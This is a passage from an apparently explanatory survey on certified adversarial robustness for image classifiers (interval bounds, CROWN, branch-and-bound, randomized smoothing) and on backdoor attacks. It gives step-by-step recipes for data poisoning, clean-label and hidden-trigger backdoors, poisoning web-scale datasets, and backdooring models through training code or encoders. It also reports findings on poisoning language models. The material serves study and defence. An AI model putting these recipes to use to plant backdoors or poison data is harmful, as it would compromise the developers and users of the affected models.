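When an attack fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed. There are far too many permitted perturbations to try individually, so a proof of robustness must cover them all at once. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact from conservative methods of proof. An exact method determines whether any permitted perturbation changes the classifier's answer, but it may take impractically long. A conservative method either proves that none does or is inconclusive, and it is sometimes inconclusive for images that are safe.

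A robustness proof shows that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier labels correctly.

### Passing intervals through a network

Take a network with two inputs, both 0.5, and an L∞ budget of 0.1, so that each input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.75$$

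It answers "cat" if $s$ is positive. Without a perturbation, $s$ is 0.25. Interval bound propagation looks for the lowest value $s$ can take by tracking a range for each unit:

1. In a linear layer, the lower end of a sum uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The upper end does the reverse. Here $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $x_1 - x_2$ between −0.2 and 0.2.
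2. ReLU replaces negative ends with zero, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15.

Since this bound is negative, the method is inconclusive. The true minimum is 0.05, so the network is robust here. The first unit reaches 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and the second reaches 0.2 only when $x_1$ is 0.6. $x_1$ can't have both values at once, but the intervals don't capture this dependence between the units.

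The error grows with depth. Suppose every layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with no ReLUs. Two such layers double both inputs, so the true ranges become twice as wide. But the computed intervals double in width at each layer, so they become four times as wide. After ten layers, the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

One remedy, called certified training, is to train the network so that the intervals stay tight. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that a network trained to do well on those bounds adapts until they are tight.

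### Straight lines and separate cases

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps formulas in terms of the inputs where intervals keep only numbers. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ equals it exactly. The other unit takes the ReLU of $z = x_1 - x_2$, which bends at zero. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.2, the straight line $0.5z + 0.1$ is never below the ReLU. Substituting this line for $h_2$ gives

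$$s \geq (x_1 + x_2) - \big(0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1\big) - 0.75 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.85$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.05, when both inputs are 0.4. This bound is closer to the true minimum than −0.15, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. When a unit raises the output instead of lowering it, the method needs a line below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and a refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best bound.

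Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If $z$ is negative, then $h_2 = 0$ and $s = x_1 + x_2 - 0.75$, which is at least 0.05. If $z$ is positive, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and $s = 2x_2 - 0.75$, which is also at least 0.05. The output is positive in both cases, so no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units could produce over a billion. Verifiers therefore use branch-and-bound, splitting one unit at a time and dropping a case as soon as its bound is tight enough to settle it. Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each case, which is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) built the case conditions into the bound, so that a GPU can handle many cases in parallel. This made branch-and-bound up to a thousand times faster.

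### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The annual VNN-COMP contest runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover 13 tools. The 24 main benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance and power grids as well as images. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

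α,β-CROWN, which combines the techniques above, won. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four image benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
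| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The 18 VGG16 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so solving them all doesn't mean that verifiers can certify an ImageNet network at the usual budgets. The other three sets are harder than a random sample because their designers removed images whose robustness a simple CROWN-style bound could already prove. Even tiny transformers are hard to verify at a budget of only 1/255, because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function.

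A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, although some of these were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the designers of that benchmark had filtered out nearly all images with adversarial examples, so it would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT had 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with finite precision. The difference can matter very close to a decision boundary.

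### What certified training achieves

One of the 2026 benchmarks is based on networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art in certified training. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. All perturbation budgets are measured in the L∞ norm.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
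| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network keeps about 75% accuracy under attack, more than twice the best certified figure. Certified training produces a network that is less accurate even without an attack, with a clean accuracy of 57.2% compared with 93.6%. Weak proofs explain almost none of the gap, because the verifier left only 1.3% of images undecided and the certified network's true robust accuracy therefore can't be above about 36.8%.

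At 2/255, verification is more of an obstacle. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be more robust than the narrower one despite its lower certified score.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another way to prove robustness is to limit how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by an L2 distance $r$ never changes a two-class score $s$ by more than $Kr$, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of $|s|/K$. The number $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant. For the linear classifier with three inputs described earlier, $s$ is 0.15 and $K$ is 2.29, so the guaranteed distance is 0.065, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

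Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$ for a deep network, but often one that is far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give $K$ = 1,024, even if the ten layers never all double the same change. Orthogonal matrices avoid most of this overestimation because they preserve distances exactly.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, and most such networks had at most 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to update the matrices with less computation and replaced convolutions with shifts of features between neighbouring positions. This let them train ImageNet networks with one to two billion weights. Certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 1 rose by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. Certifying a prediction takes one ordinary run of the network, without search or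 sampling.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it treats the classifier as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, many times over, and answers with the class that the base classifier gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

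Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for this method, and Li and colleagues a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues found the best possible guarantee. If the top class has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is more than one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16.

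The proof considers the worst classifier that would fit the facts:

1. Fix a perturbation δ. All that is known about $f$ is that it gives the top class on at least 99% of noisy copies of $x$.
2. Among all classifiers for which this is true, find the one that gives the top class least often around $x + \delta$. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics, it has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For exactly 1% of the noise to cross the boundary, it must be 2.326 standard deviations from $x$, a distance of 1.16.
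3. Adding δ moves the image towards this boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the probability of the top class falls to $\Phi(2.326 - \|\delta\|_2/0.5)$. For a perturbation of size 1, that is about 63%.
4. The top class keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, at a distance of 1.16.

The real classifier could be the least robust one consistent with $p$ and σ, so no larger radius can be proved from these two values alone.

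Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many give that class. From this count they calculate a lower limit on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They put the limit into the formula if it is above one half and abstain otherwise. When 99,000 of the new copies give the top class, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius is just under 1.15.

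The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. If the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower limit on $p$ is $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ. Certifying a larger radius therefore takes more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

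### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. Salman and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the noisy images are processed.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a public diffusion model as the denoiser. The method finds the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, has the model estimate the clean image in one step, and classifies the result. DiffPure, which comes with no proof, removes noise in many small steps. In this method, a single step was faster than many and gave better accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each extra step adds fresh noise and so can only destroy information about the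 original image.

The denoised image still differs from a real one, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. For each training image, they drew random noise, adjusted it with a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and trained the classifier on the result. The table gives certified accuracy at several L2 radii.

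| Dataset and radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Carlini and colleagues (2022) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |

The newest ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is about 9 percentage points and the lead at a radius of 0.5 could be chance. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues, which may explain the lower figures at small radii.

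On ImageNet with an L2 budget of 2, AdvXL keeps 70.4% accuracy under attack, while the best certified accuracy in the table at that budget is 40%. A stronger attack on AdvXL could narrow this gap.

### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Certification takes longer with a diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues report processing 825 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image per second on a much faster processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

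A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. But the system abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can make it abstain by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the top two classes get nearly equal votes.

Recent work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the effect of the noise with a formula and speeds up certification almost tenfold. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict a safe lower limit on $p$ from a single pass, and calibrates it on held-out data. Such calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out data, but an attacker's inputs may not.

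### From L2 to L∞

A perturbation that changes each of an image's $d$ values by ε has an L2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an L2 radius $R$ covers an L∞ budget of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. The radius of 1.16 from the worked example covers a budget of about 5.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 but less than one on ImageNet. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the noise level σ would have to be about 1.6, more than the whole brightness range.

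The L2 ball is exactly the region that these probabilities guarantee, so a better proof from the same probabilities can't help. Higher resolution alone isn't the problem, though, because larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels quadruples $\sqrt{d}$, but averaging each block of 16 pixels also cuts the noise to a quarter, which offsets the loss.

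### Patches and other changes

An adversarial patch can have a very large norm but covers only a small region, so a defence can prove robustness by counting the votes a patch could change. Suppose a classifier votes on a 32-pixel-wide image 32 times, each time using only a vertical band 4 pixels wide, starting at a different column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps at most 8 of these bands. If the attacker switches all 8 votes from the true class to its rival, the lead shrinks by 16. A result of 25 votes to 7 is a lead of 18, so no patch of that width can change the classification, whatever its position or content. This method is called derandomised smoothing because it uses every band position instead of a random sample.

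The same result doesn't cover a wider patch or two separate ones. Likewise, an L2 or L∞ certificate doesn't cover a rotated image or a sticker that exceeds the budget. It also can't rule out a backdoor, because a proof that no change of up to 8 brightness levels affects the label doesn't show what happens when a bright white square appears in the corner. Certificates against poisoned training data need a different kind of argument.

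## How is a backdoor planted through the training data?

An attacker who can add a few images to a training set can plant a backdoor without access to the training code or the weights. The images pair a trigger with the target class, and the network learns to associate the two during ordinary training. This is a form of data poisoning. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has tampered with.

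### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An attacker wants it to label anything with a white square in the corner as "truck". The attack takes four steps:

1. Choose 500 images from the other nine classes.
2. Turn a square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each image white.
3. Change the labels of these images to "truck" and leave them in the training set.
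4. Once the classifier is in use, put the same square on any image that should pass for a truck.

Only 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, or 1%, but they can account for most of the loss if the network ignores the square. Suppose that late in training the average loss on the 49,500 clean images is 0.01, for a total of 495. A stamped cat still looks like a cat, so the network might give "truck" a probability of only 0.1%, which is a loss of 6.9. The losses on the 500 stamped images then add up to about 3,450, or 87% of the total loss.

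Gradient descent can reduce this loss on all 500 images at once by learning a few weights that detect the square and raise the "truck" logit, rather than memorising the images one by one. This rule adds almost nothing to the loss on clean images, because hardly any have a white square in that corner. It also works on images the network has never seen, since it depends only on the square. The attack success rate again counts only the 9,000 test images outside the truck class.

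### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues poisoned their training data in this way, although the attacker in their scenario runs the whole training process. On MNIST, one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in real digits. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. In each case the network gave the wrong digit for at least 99.9% of images with the trigger, and its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

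In another version, the trigger made the network add one to the digit in the image, which worked more than 99% of the time. So the effect of a trigger can also depend on the rest of the image. The first layer of these networks contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

The road-sign experiment used a detector trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. When a trigger was present, the backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But with the bomb backdoor, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner who checked each class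 separately might have noticed.

The MNIST attack worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but Gu and colleagues had little reason to look for the minimum needed, because their attacker controls all the data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

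### Fainter triggers and fewer images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training set and can only add a few images. They attacked face recognition, with a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. One of their methods blends a whole picture, $k$, faintly into the photograph:

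$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

If the pattern has a weight of α = 0.2, a pixel with a value of 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The attacker can use a small α in the training images, so that the pattern is harder to notice if someone inspects them, and a larger α at test time, so that the trigger is more likely to work.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
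|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses pasted onto faces | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern, α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time | 115 | 97.4% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon, α = 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test time | 115 | 83.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in all four cases. The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. When the researchers blended glasses into the training images at α = 0.2, 57 images were enough for a success rate above 90% with purple sunglasses, but large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. The researchers suggest the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

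The poison rate is only about 0.02% (115 images out of 600,000), but the poisoned images are a much larger share of those labelled as the target. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so 115 extra images would make up about a fifth of the images labelled as a typical target. Someone who looked through that person's photographs would probably find faces that don't belong there.

### Other kinds of poisoning

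Some attackers poison training data to lower a model's accuracy on everything rather than to plant a backdoor, for example by adding outliers that pull the decision boundary out of place. Turner and colleagues note that this mostly works on simple models, because a large network can memorise the outliers without doing worse on clean data. The victim is also likely to notice the drop in accuracy and may never deploy the model.

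Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen inputs and uses no trigger. A backdoor attacker doesn't have to choose the inputs in advance, because the trigger works even on images first seen after the poisoning. The first attack in the table above falls between the two. Its five poisoned images are noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled with someone else's name, so the photograph itself acts as the trigger and the backdoor works only on close variants of it.

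### Keeping the labels correct

The attacks described so far are called dirty-label attacks because the poisoned images have false labels, which a person can spot. Turner and colleagues showed that spotting them may take little effort. They hid 100 stamped and relabelled images among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the full set by loss. They found about 20 of the poisoned images by inspecting the 300 with the highest loss.

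In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image has a label that looks correct. The obvious method, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, barely works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The network can recognise a stamped truck by its wheels and cab, so learning the trigger does little to lower the loss.

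They therefore made the poisoned images harder for a network to recognise. Before stamping each image with the trigger, they added an adversarial perturbation, found by running PGD against a separately trained robust network. Its L2 norm was limited to about 1.18 (a root mean square change of 5.4 brightness levels per value). The image still looks like a truck to a person, but its features now partly match another class, so the trigger becomes the easiest way to fit the label. With 75 such images, the attack's success rate was above 50% for half the target classes.

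A measurement during training supports this explanation. The loss on the poisoned images was low, but the loss on the same images with the trigger removed was high throughout training. The network had learned to classify the poisoned images by the trigger rather than by their content.

Turner and colleagues also tried using an image generator to blur each picture's content by moving it partway towards another class. This was less effective than adversarial perturbation. They suggest that a blurred image contains little evidence against the trigger, so the network learns only a weak association between the trigger and the target class, which the clear features of a real test image can override. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn a stronger association to outweigh it.

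Routine training practices can also weaken the attack. Many developers randomly crop and flip training images, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Copying the trigger into all four corners made the attack work better with cropping and flipping than without. The researchers also made the trigger fainter, changing each pixel in it by only 16 levels, and found that about 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the training set) were then enough. At test time they could use the full-strength trigger, which worked almost always for every target class where the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

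### Keeping the trigger out of the training images

Correct labels do not help if an inspector notices the same odd pattern on hundreds of images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, left the trigger out of the training set altogether. Their attack is aimed at people who download a pretrained network and retrain only its final part. Write φ(x) for the features that the fixed part of the network computes from an image. The attacker takes an image $u$ from the target class and an image $s$ from a chosen source class, and looks for a poisoned image $z$:

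$$\min_z \|\phi(z) - \phi(T(s))\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-u\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

With ε at 16 brightness levels, $z$ looks like the target-class image to a person, but its features in the network resemble those of a source image with the trigger on it. If the source class is "dog" and the target class is "truck", the victim sees a truck labelled "truck", while the retrained part of the network learns to classify the features of a dog with a trigger as "truck". The attacker repeats this over many source images and trigger positions so that the trigger also works on new images and in any position.

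Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean training images per class and 100 poisoned images in total, a poison rate of about 6%. A trigger that covered less than 2% of the picture cut accuracy from 98% to 40%. Since there were only two classes, about 60% of triggered source images were classified as the target class. This attack was much less effective than those with visible triggers, even though it used a far higher poison rate and only one source class.

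The method also depends on φ staying fixed. When the victim trains a whole network from scratch, the features change during training and the resemblance can disappear. *Sleeper Agent*, by Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), was the first hidden-trigger attack to work in this setting, including on ImageNet. It matches gradients instead of features. The attacker alters target-class images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered source images labelled as the target class would. While altering the images, the attacker also periodically retrains their own copy of the network so that the match doesn't depend on one early set of weights.

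### A trigger made from the target class

All these attacks start with an arbitrary pattern and force the network to connect it with the target class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, instead designed a trigger that a network would already tend to associate with that class. Their attacker needs examples only of the target class, here CIFAR-10's birds:

1. Train a substitute network on other public photographs, then briefly on the bird images.
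2. Find one perturbation that, when added to the bird images, makes the substitute as confident as possible that they are birds: $\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \sum_x L(x+\delta,\, t)$, where $t$ is "bird" and ε is 16/255.
3. Add this perturbation to a few bird images and keep their correct labels.
4. At test time, add it to any image at three times the strength.

With 25 poisoned images, this made the victim's network label 97.4% of images from the other classes as birds. Zeng and colleagues ran the other attacks at the same poison rate of 0.05%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images:

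| Attack | Labels of the poisoned images | CIFAR-10, 25 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' patch | False | 88.1% | 0.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' blended pattern | False | 78.0% | 0.5% |
| The same patch | Correct | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| The same blended pattern | Correct | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Turner and colleagues | Correct | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Saha and colleagues (one source class) | Correct | 4.9% | 2.5% |
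| Souri and colleagues (one source class) | Correct | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Correct | 97.4% | 85.8% |

The comparison disadvantages the older clean-label attacks. Turner and colleagues had needed 75 to 300 images, and Zeng and colleagues note that most earlier work used poison rates of 5% to 20%. The low success rates show that these attacks need more images, not that they don't work. But using more images also raises the risk of discovery. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class, three of the older attacks exceeded 90% success, but accuracy on clean bird images fell from 94% to about 85%.

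The Narcissus trigger resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, which can fool a network trained on clean data. But the paper reports a success rate of only 0.44% on such a network, which suggests that the attack's success depends mostly on the 25 poisoned images. The attack needed even fewer poisoned images on a face dataset, where three out of 12,454 gave a success rate of 99.9%. Zeng and colleagues think this is because faces vary less than everyday objects, so a pattern that stands for one person is easier to find.

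### Triggers without a fixed pattern

A patch or a blended picture looks the same in every poisoned image, so an inspector or a detection program can look for it. *WaNet* (2021) instead uses a slight distortion of the whole image as the trigger. Each part of the picture shifts a little, and the shifts vary smoothly, as if the picture had been printed on rubber and gently stretched. Networks detect this easily, although people are bad at noticing it. The attack had high success rates on the first networks trained on warped images, but those networks had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process rather than the warp itself.

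In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), every image gets its own trigger. A second network, the generator, takes an image and produces a pattern and a position for it. The generator's training penalises similar triggers for different images, because otherwise it could produce the same pattern for every image, as in an ordinary backdoor. The classifier is also trained to give the correct label when an image carries a trigger made for another image. The attack success rate was close to 100% on every dataset tested. A defender who found one triggered image could not expose the backdoor by copying its pattern onto other images. The attack takes extra work, since the attacker needs the generator each time they use the backdoor.

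### Physical objects as triggers

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their network, which had seen only digitally added squares as triggers in training, classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single picture shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does.

Chen and colleagues tested real glasses more thoroughly. They photographed five friends in sunglasses and in reading glasses, from five angles each time. For each person, the poisoned training images were the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited faces. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the five people to pass as the target in every photograph. The other three did not pass in every photograph even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable,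 but with 80 poisoned images they worked in at least one of the five photographs of each person.

These glasses were ordinary shop-bought ones, unlike the printed frames in Sharif and colleagues' adversarial attack, and anyone who knew about the backdoor could wear them. Zeng and colleagues also adapted their trigger for physical use, as an 8 by 8 pixel patch on a 64 by 64 pixel image. They optimised it over random positions, rotations and colour shifts, using the same EOT method that got the turtle classified as a rifle.

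### Can an attacker get images into a training set?

An employee or contractor who collects data could add a few dozen images by hand. An outsider may also be able to add images to large datasets gathered from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examines ten popular datasets and describes two ways to guarantee that malicious examples end up in them.

One attack exploits the way many image datasets collected from the web are distributed. For legal, privacy and cost reasons, their makers publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address can replace the image after the makers have checked it. The other attack, called frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages that the public can edit. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due makes a malicious edit just before it, and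 the snapshot preserves the edit even if a moderator removes it minutes later.

Both have fairly simple remedies. A dataset's makers can publish a checksum for each image so that a user's software rejects any file that has changed since, and the paper's team supplied such checks for the most popular download program. Snapshots can run in random order, or be delayed until moderators have had time to undo bad edits. But a checksum only shows that an image hasn't changed since the makers collected it. It doesn't help if the image was already poisoned by then, and inspecting the image may not reveal a clean-label attack.

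When the paper was published, its researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. As with adversarial examples, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Does the share or the number matter?

Researchers usually report a poison rate, which implies that a larger training set needs more poisoned images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for this. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to classify a given test image. The paper conjectures that no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$, up to a constant factor. Beyond that point, a random sample of $n$ examples will usually contain some poison. If $n$ is 500, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned images out of 50,000, or 1,000 out of 500,000. The best possible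 defence could therefore tolerate at most a fixed share of poisoned images, and ordinary training may fail well below that limit.

In the image results, attack success does not closely follow the share of images poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.05%, Gu and colleagues' patch succeeded 88.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the Tiny-ImageNet attack used twice as many poisoned images. The number of poisoned images alone doesn't explain the difference either, so the dataset and the trigger must matter too.

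For language models, the evidence suggests that planting a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

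Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*, mostly with language models but also with a small MNIST classifier. They fine-tuned a trained classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then read patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, but did so for only 9.8% of patched images of the other four digits. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised the latter figure to 60.5%, so testing the poisoned data alone would have badly underestimated how far the backdoor could spread. Without the clean images, every 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning data was labelled "7", so the network could associate the label with the digits as much as with the patch. Adding the clean images left the patch as the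 only feature that predicted the label.

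## How is a backdoor planted without poisoned data?

In the poisoning attacks described in the last section, the victim controls the training. But many developers download a finished network, pay another company to train one, or run training code written by strangers. Whoever supplies the model or the code can plant a backdoor even if all the victim's data are clean.

### Retraining a finished model

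Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, added a backdoor to a finished network without access to its training data:

1. Choose a shape and position for the trigger, and pick an internal unit of the network that its inputs can easily influence.
2. Use gradient descent to find trigger pixels that make this unit respond strongly.
3. Make substitute training images for every class, by changing an image until the network confidently assigns it to that class.
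4. Retrain the later layers on these images. Plain copies keep their labels, and copies with the trigger get the target label.

The trigger then worked almost every time, with little effect on accuracy for ordinary inputs.

### Malicious code, encoders and architectures

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) changed only the code that computes the loss. During training, this code copies the victim's images, adds the trigger to the copies, and includes a second loss term that penalises the model for not assigning them the attacker's label. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model. Inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal the attack, because the altered copies exist only in memory.

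Developers also download pretrained encoders, which turn images into features, and train a small classifier on top. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered an encoder so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same features as a reference image of the target class. A classifier trained on top of this encoder inherits the backdoor, even if its training data is clean. In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Yao and colleagues (2019) targeted a class that the original model did not have. The backdoor becomes active when a developer adapts the model to a task that includes this class. Both attacks rely on the developer keeping most of the pretrained layers unchanged.

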